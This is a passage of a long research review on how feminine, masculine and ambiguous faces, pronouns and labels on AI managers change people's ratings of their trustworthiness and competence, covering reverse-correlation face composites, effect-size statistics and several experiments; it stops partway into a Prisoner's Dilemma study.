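# How feminine, masculine and ambiguous faces on AI agents affect ratings of trustworthiness and competence

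## Terms, theories and how these ratings are measured

AI systems that interview, advise or manage people often appear on screen with a human-like face, which most viewers take for a man's or a woman's. Psychologists use "anthropomorphism" to mean both giving a machine human features and attributing human qualities to it. A gender cue is any feature that suggests an AI agent is male or female, such as its face, name, pronouns or voice. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments that change the gender cue, keep the rest of the machine the same and ask people how trustworthy or competent it is. The results conflict. In some experiments, people rated agents with feminine faces higher. In others, they rated female-presenting agents lower, the effect depended on the task, or there was no effect.

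*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,505 people in all. In both, three strangers met online and tried to pick a robber out of five similar cartoon characters. They were told that an AI manager would choose the best player, who would get an extra £0.50. In one experiment, the decision came from a manager with a feminine face, a masculine face or an ambiguous face (one that viewers do not reliably see as male or female, in this case a blend of the two). In the other, the manager had no face, and the only sign of its gender was "she" or "he" in a line of text describing it. The winner was actually chosen at random, so no version of the manager judged better than another.

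### What participants rate

After the decision, participants score the manager from 0 to 10. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025), an earlier experiment with the same game, uses typical wording: "How trustworthy do you think the manager was" when it chose who got the bonus, with 0 for very untrustworthy and 10 for very trustworthy. Similar questions cover competence, fairness and willingness to work with such a manager again, with one question per trait. Participants also rate a "trained AI" manager in general before the game starts, so researchers can see how much the experience changed their ratings.

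The wording of a question can affect ratings as much as the face does. In their text experiment, Han and colleagues asked how competent the manager's evaluation was. In their face experiment, they asked how competent the manager "appears". Participants answered this with the picture still on screen, right after rating how feminine and how masculine the face looked. (Those two ratings measure perceived gender, as opposed to the gender the researchers intended.) Asking about appearance while showing a face probably leads people to judge by looks.

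A trustworthiness rating measures opinion, not reliance, which is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a decision to it when one could do otherwise. Participants in the manager game had no such choice, because they could not reject the decision or appeal against it. The decision was also drawn at random, so their ratings could not reflect the manager's accuracy, and no rating was more correct about its skill than another.

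People's ratings of an agent do not always match their behaviour. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou had 85 students learn facts from a talking app. The students rated tutors with a Spanish accent as less competent than tutors with an American one, yet they remembered the facts about equally well from both. Still, Cao and Zheng argue in *Servant Leadership Through a Gendered Lens* (2026) that perceived effectiveness shapes a human leader's authority and people's willingness to follow, whatever the leader's actual record. The same may well be true of an AI manager, but a difference in ratings alone does not show that people would obey one face more than another.

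### Four theories and what they predict

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed the idea that computers are social actors. They argued that people automatically treat machines by the social rules they use with one another, even though they know machines have no feelings. The proposed evolutionary reason is that only living creatures behaved socially for nearly all of human history, so the brain has no separate response to machines that do. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested this on gender with 40 participants and computers whose only gender cue was a voice. They found all three stereotypes they looked for. For instance, participants rated a female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers.

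This theory predicts that people will rate a feminine AI manager as they would rate a woman in the same job, but it doesn't by itself predict whether femininity will raise or lower the rating. Nass had a more specific finding, telling Stanford News in 1995 that listeners took female voices to be "less effective evaluators and more nurturing" than male ones. Since an AI manager evaluates people, this suggests that a feminine one would be rated lower.

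More recent studies raise doubts about whether the theory still holds. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated a 1994 experiment in which people rated a computer tutor more highly when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another one. The original ratings were 5.6 and 4.5, with about ten people per group. In the repeat, with 132 people, both ratings were 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect holds only while a technology is new, but allows that people today may assume all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on both machines. Jones and Zellou modelled their tutoring app on the 1997 voice study and found no effect of voice gender on ratings or memory.

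Neither failure is strong evidence about faces. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026), the theory in its current form applies only when a machine has enough social cues to stop people from seeing it as a mere conduit for information. A face has far more of these cues than a plain desktop computer. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) also predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots, because they are still new and have richer social cues.

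For gender, the theory also requires people to see the machine as male or female and then apply their beliefs about men and women to it. There is good recent evidence for the first step. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults each hold five short text chats with a language model that they knew was an AI. The researchers prompted the model to write in a style between "very masculine" (0) and "very feminine" (6), and participants' ratings of its gender moved with the prompt. When the prompt was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. So a text-only agent is not automatically genderless. But the researchers did not ask about trust or competence, and people can presumably notice a gendered style without rating the machine higher or lower because of it.

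The stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues developed, holds that people judge one another on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions). Cao and Zheng count trustworthiness as part of warmth, and they say that people who judge someone to be warm tend to rate that person as less competent. Stereotypes place women high on warmth and lower on competence, so a feminine AI manager should score higher than a masculine one on trust and lower on competence.

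The competence part of that prediction may be out of date. *Women at Work* (Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, 2023), a review of research on bias at work, cites an analysis of US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 in which the perceived gap in competence between women and men had faded, but the gap in agency, meaning assertiveness and the drive to take charge, had hardly changed. If people no longer think women are less able, the model predicts that a feminine manager has an advantage in trust and no disadvantage in competence.

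The word "trustworthy" is also a problem, because a participant who says that a manager was trustworthy in making an award might mean that the manager was honest or that the manager was reliable. Heilman and colleagues list honesty among the traits that go with warmth, and reliability among those that go with competence.

Alice Eagly and Steven Karau set out role congruity theory in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (2002). People expect women to be caring and leaders to be assertive, and Eagly and Karau trace two forms of prejudice to this mismatch. People see women as less promising candidates for leadership than men, and they judge the behaviour expected of a leader less favourably when a woman does it. Applied to machines, the theory predicts lower ratings for a feminine AI manager, especially on competence and suitability for leadership.

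The size of that penalty should depend on how masculine the job seems. *Are leader stereotypes masculine?* (Koenig et al., 2011), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found that people picture leaders as masculine, but less so than in earlier decades. The stereotype was also weaker in education, and weaker for mid-level positions than for high ones. Handing out fifty pence after a cartoon puzzle has little in common with running a company, so I would expect role congruity to have only a weak effect there.

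The lack-of-fit model, which Madeline Heilman first proposed in 1983, starts from the same mismatch and explains how it leads to a bad rating. When people think a job requires masculine qualities and assume that a woman lacks them, they expect her to do poorly and interpret the evidence in that light. Heilman and colleagues stress that this does not always happen. People have no reason to expect failure if they do not see the job as male, and they have little room to distort evidence that is clear and relevant. When criteria are vague or information is missing, people fill the gaps from the stereotype. *Combatting gender discrimination* (Heilman and Caleo, 2018) accordingly divides remedies into those that make women seem better suited to the job and those that keep low expectations from affecting the evaluation.

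The model therefore predicts a penalty for a feminine AI manager when participants know nothing about its ability, and little or no penalty when they have good evidence of it. Han and colleagues based their experiments on this prediction. In the text version, they described some managers as strong, confident problem-solvers and others as hesitant, and expected the strong description to reduce any bias against the female AI.

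That remedy could also backfire. *Unfit or disliked* (2024) distinguishes the low expectations that come from poor fit from the social penalty that women incur when they break the stereotype. The strong description in the text experiment had the manager pushing its ideas against opposition, the sort of behaviour that draws this penalty. The logic of fit should also apply to men in jobs that people see as feminine, but Manzi (2019), in *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, found mixed evidence for this.

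Compared with a masculine AI manager, a feminine one should fare as follows:

| Theory | Trustworthiness | Competence | What would weaken the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | As for a woman in the job | As for a woman in the job; lower, going by Nass's voice results | Few social cues, or a familiar technology |
| Stereotype content model | Higher | Lower | A fading belief that women are less competent |
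| Role congruity theory | Lower | Lower | A job that people do not see as masculine |
| Lack-of-fit model | No direct prediction | Lower without clear evidence of ability, about equal with it | A job that people do not see as masculine |

The theories make conflicting predictions about trust. None predicts that people will rate a feminine manager highest on competence in a job they see as masculine, but Han and colleagues found this result with faces.

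### Reading the statistics

Most of these experiments vary several factors at once, such as the manager's gender and the outcome valence, meaning whether the decision was good or bad for the person doing the rating. A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all levels of the others. An interaction means that the difference one factor makes depends on another. For example, if people with good outcomes rate a feminine manager one point above a masculine one, and an equal number of people with bad outcomes rate it one point below, the main effect of gender is zero even though gender affected ratings in both groups. A finding of "no main effect" can therefore mean either that gender had no influence or that it had opposite influences that cancelled out.

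Researchers who preregister a study put their hypotheses and design, and usually their planned analysis, on public record before they collect the data. Readers can then tell a prediction that came true from a pattern that someone noticed afterwards. This matters here because, with six ratings, three versions of gender and two outcomes, the experiments produce so many comparisons that some differences will look convincing by chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, p < .05, one test in twenty will appear significant even when there is no real difference.

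Significance does not measure size. For that, most of these papers report partial eta squared, the variance that an effect accounts for as a share of that variance plus the unexplained variance:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. Another common measure, Cohen's f, follows directly from it:

f = √(η² / (1 − η²))

A partial eta squared of .01 gives f = √(.01 / .99), or about .10, which is a small effect by the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb (.25 is medium and .40 large). With two groups of equal size, the averages then differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is half a point if ratings on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A random person from the higher-scoring group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if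 the groups did not differ. For comparison, winning or losing the bonus had a partial eta squared of .062 for trust in the text experiment.

Detecting effects this small takes large samples. Han and colleagues calculated that their experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an f of .121 with text and .112 with faces, equivalent to partial eta squared values of about .014 and .012. Those figures apply to a test across all twelve combinations of conditions at once. With the same samples, a test of the three gender conditions alone would have the same chance of detecting a smaller f, roughly .09 with text and .08 with faces. A partial eta squared of .01 is therefore close to the smallest effect that a study of a thousand participants can reliably detect, and a study with one or two hundred could easily miss it.

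## The view that a face brings out gender judgements that text does not

Han and colleagues argue that people who read about an AI manager judge it by how capable it sounds and pay little attention to its gender. When people see the manager's face, they give capability less weight, and their ratings depend partly on whether the face looks like a woman's or a man's. SOHAM's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), from the Centre for Sociology of Humans and Machines at Trinity College Dublin, summarises the claim: "adding a face shifts evaluation from performance to social perception". The evidence comes from running the same game twice, once with a written description of the manager and once with a picture.

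### The game

Before playing, participants rated four kinds of manager in general: a trained AI, an experienced human, an experienced man and an experienced woman. They used six scales from 0 to 10, covering trustworthiness, competence, fairness, suitability as a leader, suitability as a teammate, and their own willingness to work under such a manager in a small team.

They then saw a cartoon crime scene and read that a robber with blue trousers, a striped hat and a moustache had stolen a watch. They had two minutes to pick the culprit from five similar characters by moving a slider. If time ran out, the system recorded the slider's position. This solo round taught them the task and gave each of them a performance to be judged, so that a later verdict on who had played best would make sense.

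For the second round, the software put each participant in a team with two others who had finished the first. The team got the same puzzle with a chat box and an instruction to agree on an answer, but each person still submitted their own. Before starting, they learned that an AI manager would choose the team's best player. The £0.50 bonus was noticeable next to the £1.50 that everyone in the face experiment received for taking part.

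After participants submitted their answers, a waiting screen made it look as if the manager was thinking. A final screen then told them whether the manager had chosen them. Because the selection was random, those chosen and those not chosen did not differ in skill on average, and any difference in how they rated the manager came from the outcome.

Participants then rated this manager on the same six scales. For each scale, Han and colleagues subtracted the participant's earlier rating of AI managers in general from the new rating. A positive result means that the participant rated this manager higher than AI managers in general. The subtraction removes much of the difference between people who like AI and people who distrust it. So when the researchers report higher ratings for feminine faces, they mean that people's opinions changed more favourably.

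### A manager described in words

In the text experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of their manager before learning its decision. The description used "she", "he" or no indication of gender, and made the manager sound either highly competent or hesitant.

The pronoun had no measurable effect on the ratings. Participants had reason to think about gender, because they had rated male and female managers on separate pages just before the game, and a question after the decision asked them to identify their own manager's gender. If a pronoun easily triggered stereotypes about an AI manager, this procedure should have made the effect more likely to appear. However, some participants may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to be even-handed.

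A single pronoun is also a weak gender cue, and the manager in this game never talked to anyone. The result therefore applies to an agent that people know only from one short description, and may not extend to a chatbot with a distinctive way of writing.

The competence description made a difference mainly among people who had missed the bonus. They reacted less harshly to a manager that sounded capable than to one that sounded hesitant, whatever its gender. Han and colleagues list the improved ratings as fairness, competence and leadership in their abstract, but as leadership, trust and willingness to work with the manager in their discussion, so only leadership appears in both.

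They call this a buffering effect. A plausible reason is that people who were refused saw the decision as fair if the judge seemed capable and as a mistake if the judge seemed hesitant, whereas people who won had no refusal to explain.

The researchers had expected a strong description to close the gap that the lack-of-fit model predicts between female and male managers, but they found no gap, even for the hesitant manager. The experiment therefore shows that a strong description helps an AI manager with people it has disappointed, but not whether it would reduce gender bias where bias exists. This result is consistent with the model if participants did not see the manager's job as masculine.

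### How reverse correlation produces a face

For the face experiment, the researchers needed pictures that looked male or female and more or less competent without words. They used reverse correlation rather than photographs of real people, which would have introduced a particular hairstyle, age and level of attractiveness. The method averages the noisy images people choose to produce a picture of how they imagine a type of person. *Visualising mental representations* (2017), a primer on the method, describes the usual procedure.

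The task starts with a base face with slightly blurred outlines, typically an average of many photographs. A computer adds random noise, a pattern of light and dark patches that slightly changes how the face looks. One pattern may make the jaw seem heavier, and another may make the mouth seem to smile. In the most common version, the computer makes two images from each pattern, adding the pattern to the base face in one and subtracting it in the other. The participant sees them side by side and picks the one that looks more like, say, a competent woman. Participants typically make between 300 and 1,000 such choices, usually with new noise each time.

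The computer then averages the noise from the images they chose and puts the result back on the base face:

composite = base face + k × (s₁N₁ + s₂N₂ + … + sₙNₙ) / n

N₁ is the noise pattern in the first pair, and s₁ is +1 if the participant chose the image with the pattern added and −1 if they chose the one with it subtracted. n is the number of pairs, and k is a constant that makes the average strong enough to see. A patch of noise that didn't influence the choices gets a plus sign about as often as a minus sign, so it mostly cancels out. After 400 pairs, its typical strength in the average is a twentieth of its strength in a single pair, because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of n. A patch that made the face look more like a competent woman gets a plus sign more often, so it remains visible.

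In one early demonstration without a base image, participants looked at visual static and reported when they saw a letter S. The average of the patterns in which they saw one did show an S, but this took 20,000 trials. A base face cuts the number to a few hundred because the noise only has to alter an existing face. The method is called "reverse" because the participants decide what counts as the signal, whereas in an ordinary perception experiment the researcher hides a signal in the noise.

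The method is useful mainly because participants can apply criteria they could not put into words, so the finished face can also show traits that nobody asked about. In one study that the primer describes, people built composites of male managers and male nursery teachers. Other people judged the managers' faces cold and competent, and the nursery teachers' faces warm and incompetent. In *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception*, Dotsch and Todorov (2012) had participants choose the more trustworthy-looking of two faces. The resulting composite had a faint smile and slightly feminine features, while the untrustworthy one looked slightly angry and more masculine. People therefore seem to associate a trustworthy face with femininity even when the task has nothing to do with gender or machines.

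Han and colleagues recruited 152 people to choose between pairs of noisy faces. Each person looked for one of four types: a high-competence woman, a low-competence woman, a high-competence man or a low-competence man. The researchers averaged the choices into four composite faces, then blended the male and female composites at each competence level to make two ambiguous faces.

A separate group of 226 raters, who had not taken part in making the faces, judged the results. Their average ratings were as follows, with the competence and warmth columns each combining several related traits:

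| Composite face | Femininity | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, high competence | 7.08 | 6.61 | 6.16 |
| Blended, high competence | 5.03 | 6.09 | 5.84 |
| Male, high competence | 2.69 | 6.18 | 5.75 |
| Female, low competence | 7.50 | 5.74 | 6.39 |
| Blended, low competence | 6.11 | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| Male, low competence | 5.16 | 4.28 | 4.73 |

As intended, raters saw the female composites as more feminine than the male ones, and the high-competence composites as more competent than the low-competence ones. But the female and male faces differed by 4.39 points in rated femininity at high competence and by only 2.34 at low competence. Raters saw the low-competence "male" face as about as feminine as the high-competence blend.

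The female composites also scored higher than the male ones on competence and warmth at both levels, before any manager had made a decision. Some of the feminine managers' later advantage may therefore have come from these particular pictures rather than from beliefs about women in general.

The low-competence faces were also blurrier and more pixelated. The researchers suggest that people share a fairly clear idea of what a competent person looks like but imagine incompetent people in many different ways, so their choices average out to a less distinct face. None of the six faces could be mistaken for a photograph. Such composites tend to look "noisy, pixelated, and blurry, or altogether computer-generated", according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*. This artificial look may matter less for an AI manager than for a supposed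 human, since people expect an AI's portrait to be artificial.

*The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* warns that having one group make the faces and another rate them can produce false positives, because the ratings don't account for how much a composite face would have varied if different people had made it. Adding more raters does not help, since they all look at the same few pictures.

### Ratings of managers with faces

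The face experiment had 1,348 participants. A picture of the manager replaced the written description, so participants read nothing about its gender or ability. They saw the face when they learned they would have a manager, on the waiting screen, and while they rated the manager.

Some participants saw the "male" face as fairly feminine, some saw the "female" face as fairly masculine, and ratings of the blended face varied widely. Han and colleagues therefore grouped participants by the gender they perceived rather than the gender the face was meant to have. A face counted as feminine for participants who rated it more feminine than masculine, masculine for those who rated it more masculine than feminine, and ambiguous for those who gave equal ratings. This grouping reflects what participants saw, but it also means that their perceptions, rather than random assignment, determined which group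 they were in.

To justify combining the masculinity and femininity ratings, the researchers ran a principal component analysis, which finds the single score that captures the most variation in a set of ratings. This score was in effect masculinity minus femininity and captured 76% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about −.52 between two standardised ratings. People who found a face more feminine usually found it less masculine, but there were many exceptions.

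Perceived gender affected two of the six ratings. Participants trusted managers with feminine faces more than managers with masculine faces (F = 4.16, p = .016, partial eta squared = .006) and rated them as more competent (F = 6.23, p = .002, partial eta squared = .009). (F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when a factor makes no difference.) Managers with ambiguous faces scored between the two on both ratings and did not differ significantly from either group. Perceived gender had no significant effect on ratings of fairness, leadership, suitability as a teammate or willingness to work with the manager.

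Whether people won the bonus mattered far more than perceived gender, and it affected all six ratings. The table below gives partial eta squared for both factors. The last two columns separate participants who won the bonus from those who did not.

| Rating | Outcome, everyone | Perceived gender, everyone | Perceived gender, winners | Perceived gender, losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | .072 | .006 (p = .016) | .021 (p = .011) | .001 (p = .61) |
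| Competence | .059 | .009 (p = .002) | .020 (p = .012) | .006 (p = .056) |
| Fairness | .072 | Not significant | .014 (p = .051) | .000 (p = .99) |
| Leadership | .084 | Not significant | .008 (p = .19) | .002 (p = .38) |
| Teammate | .071 | Not significant | .003 (p = .51) | .000 (p = .91) |
| Willingness to work with it | .075 | Not significant | .008 (p = .19) | .001 (p = .66) |

Winning or losing a random draw for fifty pence accounted for about twelve times as much variance in trust in the manager as the perceived gender of its face did, and nearly seven times as much in ratings of its competence. The outcome effects (Cohen's f) ranged from .25 to .30, which is medium by the usual rule of thumb. The gender effects were .08 for trust and just under .10 for competence, slightly below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

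The gender effects were larger among winners, with an f of about .14 for both trust and competence, and none reached significance among losers. The researchers write that every p value in the losing group was above .22, but their table gives .056 for the effect of perceived gender on competence, so a difference in competence ratings may have remained. The losing group was about twice as large as the winning one (the degrees of freedom imply 908 people and 437), so a shortage of participants does not explain its weaker results. But the interaction between gender and outcome was not significant, so the contrast between winners and losers is only suggestive.

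Han and colleagues also compared individual faces within each group. Among both winners and losers, differences appeared only with high-competence faces. Winners rated feminine managers above masculine ones on trust, competence, leadership, suitability as a teammate and willingness to work with them, and above ambiguous ones on fairness. Losers rated feminine managers above masculine ones only on competence, and above ambiguous ones only on leadership.

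The researchers conclude that a good outcome amplifies the effect of a gendered face when the manager also looks competent. The high-competence faces were sharper and differed more in femininity, and this stronger gender cue is a simpler explanation for part of the result.

The competence that the researchers had built into the faces had a small effect on ratings of competence (F = 4.22, p = .040, partial eta squared = .003) and no significant effect on the other five ratings. Perceived gender accounted for about three times as much of the variance in competence ratings as the faces' intended competence did.

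### Why a face might change the judgement

Han and colleagues explain the contrast between text and faces by a shift in how people think. Someone who reads a description has a few explicit statements to go on. They use the ones about ability, which help them judge whether the manager can pick the best player, and can easily ignore a pronoun. When people see a face, they respond to it as they would to another person. They sort it as male or female almost at once, which brings to mind their beliefs about men and women. Their impression of the manager as a kind of person then displaces information that is relevant to the task. On this account, people use a gender-stereotype heuristic, a quick judgement based on beliefs about men or women instead of on the manager's performance.

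The design gives this argument some support. Both experiments used the same puzzle, bonus, random draw and order of events, so the obvious explanation for any difference is how the manager was presented. The competence ratings also support the argument, because the 226 raters could easily see which faces were meant to look competent, yet participants in the game made little use of that cue. However, looking competent is weaker evidence of ability than a description of how someone works, and no participant saw both a face and a written description.

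Good independent evidence indicates that people sort faces by gender quickly. Zheng and Han (2025), in *Priority of spontaneous gender categorization of same-sex faces in young adults*, recorded the brain activity of 112 Chinese students who watched a series of faces and pressed a button whenever the same face appeared twice in a row. The task required them to tell individuals apart but gave them no reason to think about gender. Even so, one brain response, 170 to 210 milliseconds after a face appeared, was weaker when the faces in a series were all of one gender than when they were mixed. A response that weakens with repetition suggests that the brain has registered what the faces have in common.

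But viewers' brains showed this effect only for faces of their own sex, so the sorting may not be automatic enough for the explanation to hold. If the sorting does drive the ratings, men and women might rate the same manager differently.

The blurriness of the composites probably doesn't stop people from judging their gender. *The Other-Race and Other-Species Effect during a Sex Categorization Task* cites earlier work in which people could tell the sex of a face in about 150 milliseconds, even when filters had blurred it. Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Can I Trust This Person?*, cite evidence that people infer character traits from a face within 100 milliseconds.

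Experiments with robots support the idea that people who see a gender in a machine also apply gender stereotypes to it. Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012) reprints the abstract of a study by Eyssel and Hegel, who gave a robot either short hair and a male look or long hair and a female one. People saw the male robot as more agentic, or assertive, and the female robot as more communal, or caring. Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2019), in *The (fe)male robot*, changed only a robot's waist, hips and shoulders. People trusted the robot with the female body shape more, but rated both versions as equally agentic.

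That second result is close to what Han and colleagues found for trust, and it suggests that their explanation may apply to visible bodies in general, including faces. Neither robot study had a text-only version, so they show that visual gender cues can affect judgement, but not that text would have had no effect.

The claim that faces displace better information is harder to establish. The best support comes from *Can we reduce facial biases?* (Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues, 2020), in which participants gave verdicts in mock legal cases. They found defendants with untrustworthy-looking faces guilty more often. In one experiment, the researchers taught some of the 979 participants about this bias. The lesson weakened their belief that a face reveals personality, but their verdicts were as biased as before.

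In another study, with 975 people, participants gave a first verdict from the facts of the case and a final one after seeing the defendant's photograph. Most kept their first verdict. Those who changed it mostly moved in the direction the face suggested, and on average the procedure made the bias worse. A face can evidently change a conclusion that people have already reached from the relevant facts.

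However, other information easily outweighs the face when it is very clear. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, had people decide how much of 100 virtual pounds to send to a partner. The money tripled on the way, and the partner could return some of it or keep it all. When participants saw only a computer-generated face, they sent 42% more to trustworthy-looking partners than to untrustworthy-looking ones. When they also saw how often each partner had returned money, the difference fell to 6%. Partners with a good record received 67 pounds on average and those with a bad record 21, whatever their faces looked like.

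In that game, people judged mainly by the record, and the face added a small bias. An AI manager with a published record of accurate decisions might therefore lose little from having a masculine face. The manager in Han and colleagues' face experiment had no record, and a face should count most when there is none. Participants may have relied on the face because they had little other information. That explanation fits the results at least as well as the claim that a face makes people disregard what they know.

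The explanation also has to account for why the face did not affect ratings after bad news. If people sort faces by gender automatically, they should do it whether they win or lose. Han and colleagues answer that bad news overshadows everything else, so the face still makes an impression but does not affect the rating. That is reasonable, but in the text experiment the competence description mattered most to people who had lost, so disappointment does not make people ignore everything about a manager. Perhaps people who lose look for a reason to accept or reject the decision, and find one in a statement about ability but not in a face.

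### An unexpected disadvantage for masculine faces

Han and colleagues preregistered a prediction of bias against female AI managers. When the managers had faces, the researchers found a difference in the opposite direction, which they describe as a relative disadvantage for masculine-looking managers. This result needs replication more than a confirmed prediction would, because they did not predict it.

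The idea that faces trigger gender categorisation predicts that perceived gender will affect ratings, but not whether feminine faces will be rated higher or lower. To explain why feminine faces did better, the researchers draw on the stereotype content model. They propose that people judged the text manager mainly on competence, whereas a face also led them to consider warmth, which favoured feminine managers. This explanation fits the trust ratings, because in the 226 raters' judgements of the faces, trustworthiness clustered with warmth, fairness and attractiveness, separately from competence, leadership and dominance.

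This explanation works less well for competence, where the model predicts a disadvantage for women or, if the old stereotype has faded, no difference. A halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait improves the ratings of others, could explain the competence ratings. Pandeirada and colleagues note that ratings of how trustworthy a face looks correlate strongly with other judgements of the face, and they cite a proposal by the psychologist Alexander Todorov that such ratings may reflect a general evaluation of it. If people liked the feminine faces better, they might have rated them higher on competence as well.

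But a general liking should have raised the other ratings too. Fairness, suitability as a teammate and willingness to work together were in the same cluster as trustworthiness, and none showed a significant overall effect. Either the liking was too weak to have a detectable effect on every rating, or part of the pattern is chance.

The original prediction was sensible because, in an earlier experiment with the same game and no faces, Cui and Yasseri had found that people who missed the bonus reacted more negatively to a female AI manager than to a male one.

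## The view that female-presenting AI is treated worse

That result and two other experiments support the view that people treat female-presenting AI worse than male-presenting AI. In a virtual-reality office, people shared less money with a female-looking assistant than with a male-looking one that did the same work. Among people who refused to cooperate with their partner in an online game, taking advantage of the partner's goodwill was most common when the partner was a "female" AI.

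The expectation that women will be warm could explain all three results. Cui and Yasseri cite research in which people held female managers to higher standards of warmth and likability than male ones. If people apply this expectation to machines, they will expect a female agent to be accommodating, and may then exploit it, undervalue its work and resent it when it disappoints them. According to role congruity theory, people also accept a woman's authority less readily than a man's, which matters for an AI that hands out bonuses.

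None of the three experiments varied only the face. The office study used a whole body, including a face, and the other two used labels.

### Ratings after losing the bonus

Cui and Yasseri recruited 556 US adults for the robber game. They told each team that its manager was an experienced human or a trained AI, and labelled the manager as female, male or of unspecified gender. A stock picture showed whether the manager was human or AI, but only the label indicated gender.

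Participants read that the researchers had trained each AI manager only on data from people who shared one gender identity, and had then given the AI that identity. The label "female AI" therefore implied that the AI had learned from women, which a pronoun alone would not. Participants who distrusted it may have been doubting women's judgement rather than reacting to a machine that seemed female.

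Before the game, participants had no strong preference between human and AI managers or between male and female ones. Differences appeared after the manager had announced the winner. To measure them, Cui and Yasseri fitted one regression for women and another for men. In outline, each has this form:

rating = constant + earlier ratings + age and education + group effect + slope × perceived contribution

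The earlier ratings are the participant's pre-game opinions of managers of that type and gender. Perceived contribution is the participant's rating of their own work minus the average rating they gave their two teammates. The group effect has a separate value for each combination of outcome, manager type and manager gender. Each value is the difference in points between that group and people who won the bonus from a male human manager, with everything else in the equation held equal.

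The group effects for people who lost were as follows:

| Manager | Fairness, women | Trust, women | Competence, women | Fairness, men | Trust, men | Competence, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female AI | −3.47 | −3.16 | −2.86 | −2.87 | −2.37 | −2.71 |
| Unspecified AI | −3.60 | −3.02 | −2.94 | −2.00 | −1.71 | −2.32 |
| Male AI | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.23 | −1.36 | −1.10 | −1.45 |
| Female human | −2.21 | −1.91 | −1.93 | −2.57 | −2.18 | −2.81 |
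| Unspecified human | −2.34 | −2.08 | −2.18 | −0.71 | −0.27 | −1.00 |
| Male human | −1.64 | −1.72 | −1.60 | −1.46 | −1.33 | −1.67 |

Both women and men who lost under the female AI gave it lower ratings for fairness, trust and competence than those who lost under the male AI gave theirs. Among women, the gaps were 2.1 points for fairness, 1.8 for trust and 1.6 for competence. Among men, they were 1.5 points for fairness and 1.3 for both trust and competence.

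All six of the female AI's values differ significantly from zero, and none of the male AI's do. Each value is a comparison with people who won under a human man, so this doesn't prove that the two AIs differ from each other. But a direct comparison would probably have been significant for fairness. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the regressions included 246 women and 245 men, or about 27 losers of each sex per version of the manager. With groups of that size, the standard error of the fairness gap is roughly 0.8 points for women and 0.7 for men, and both gaps are more than twice that. The men's gaps in trust and competence are borderline.

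These differences are several times larger than the advantage that Han and colleagues found for feminine faces. However, with groups this small, only large differences can reach significance, so significant results tend to overstate the true effect. In Han and colleagues' much larger text experiment, the pronoun had no such effect.

Losers also rated an AI manager as less fair when they thought they had contributed more than their teammates. For each point by which they rated their own contribution higher, their fairness rating fell by 0.44 points, among both men and women. When women rated human managers, it fell by 0.75 points. A three-point difference would therefore lower the AI's rating by about 1.3 points, nearly as much as the gap between men's ratings of the female and male AI.

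### Whether the female AI was singled out

Cui and Yasseri conclude that people who lost were especially negative about female AI managers, but the ratings of managers of unspecified gender cast doubt on this. Women who lost rated the unspecified AI as harshly as the female one on fairness (−3.60 against −3.47), and the two were within 0.15 points on trust and competence. Removing the female label would not have improved these women's ratings of the AI, though a male label would have improved them a great deal.

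Comparing the AI managers with human ones also shows that women who lost judged the female AI no more harshly than the AI with no stated gender. They rated each 1.26 points lower on fairness than its human counterpart. They rated the male AI slightly fairer than the male human.

The evidence for a female penalty is stronger among men. Their fairness ratings fell from the male AI (−1.36) to the unspecified AI (−2.00) to the female AI (−2.87), although the difference between the unspecified and female AIs is too small to be reliable in groups of this size. But men judged female human managers almost as harshly as female AI managers, and slightly more harshly on competence. They seem to have reacted to the manager being female, whether it was a human or an AI.

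It is unclear why women would treat an AI of unspecified gender like a female one. Cui and Yasseri cite a study in which people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than as female. If participants had assumed the unspecified AI was male, it should have done about as well as the male one. Women may have distrusted AI managers in general and found the male label reassuring, or they may have found a manager odd when the researchers pointedly left out its gender. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

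The idea that bad news increases the bias also fits men better than women. Men who lost rated the female AI 2.7 points less fair than men who won did, but the male AI only 0.7 points less fair. Among women, the differences were 2.3 and 1.9 points, because women rated the female AI lower than the male AI even when they had won. Cui and Yasseri also report that winners were more positive about male managers. With AI managers, this was true only of women; men who won rated the female AI slightly fairer than the male one. These comparisons are weak because there were only about 14 winners of each sex per version of the manager.

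### Exploitation and distrust

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) reports an experiment in which 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The AI is a partner in the game and has no authority over anyone. *iScience* published the final version of the paper in late 2025.

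Four payoffs define the game:

T > R > P > S

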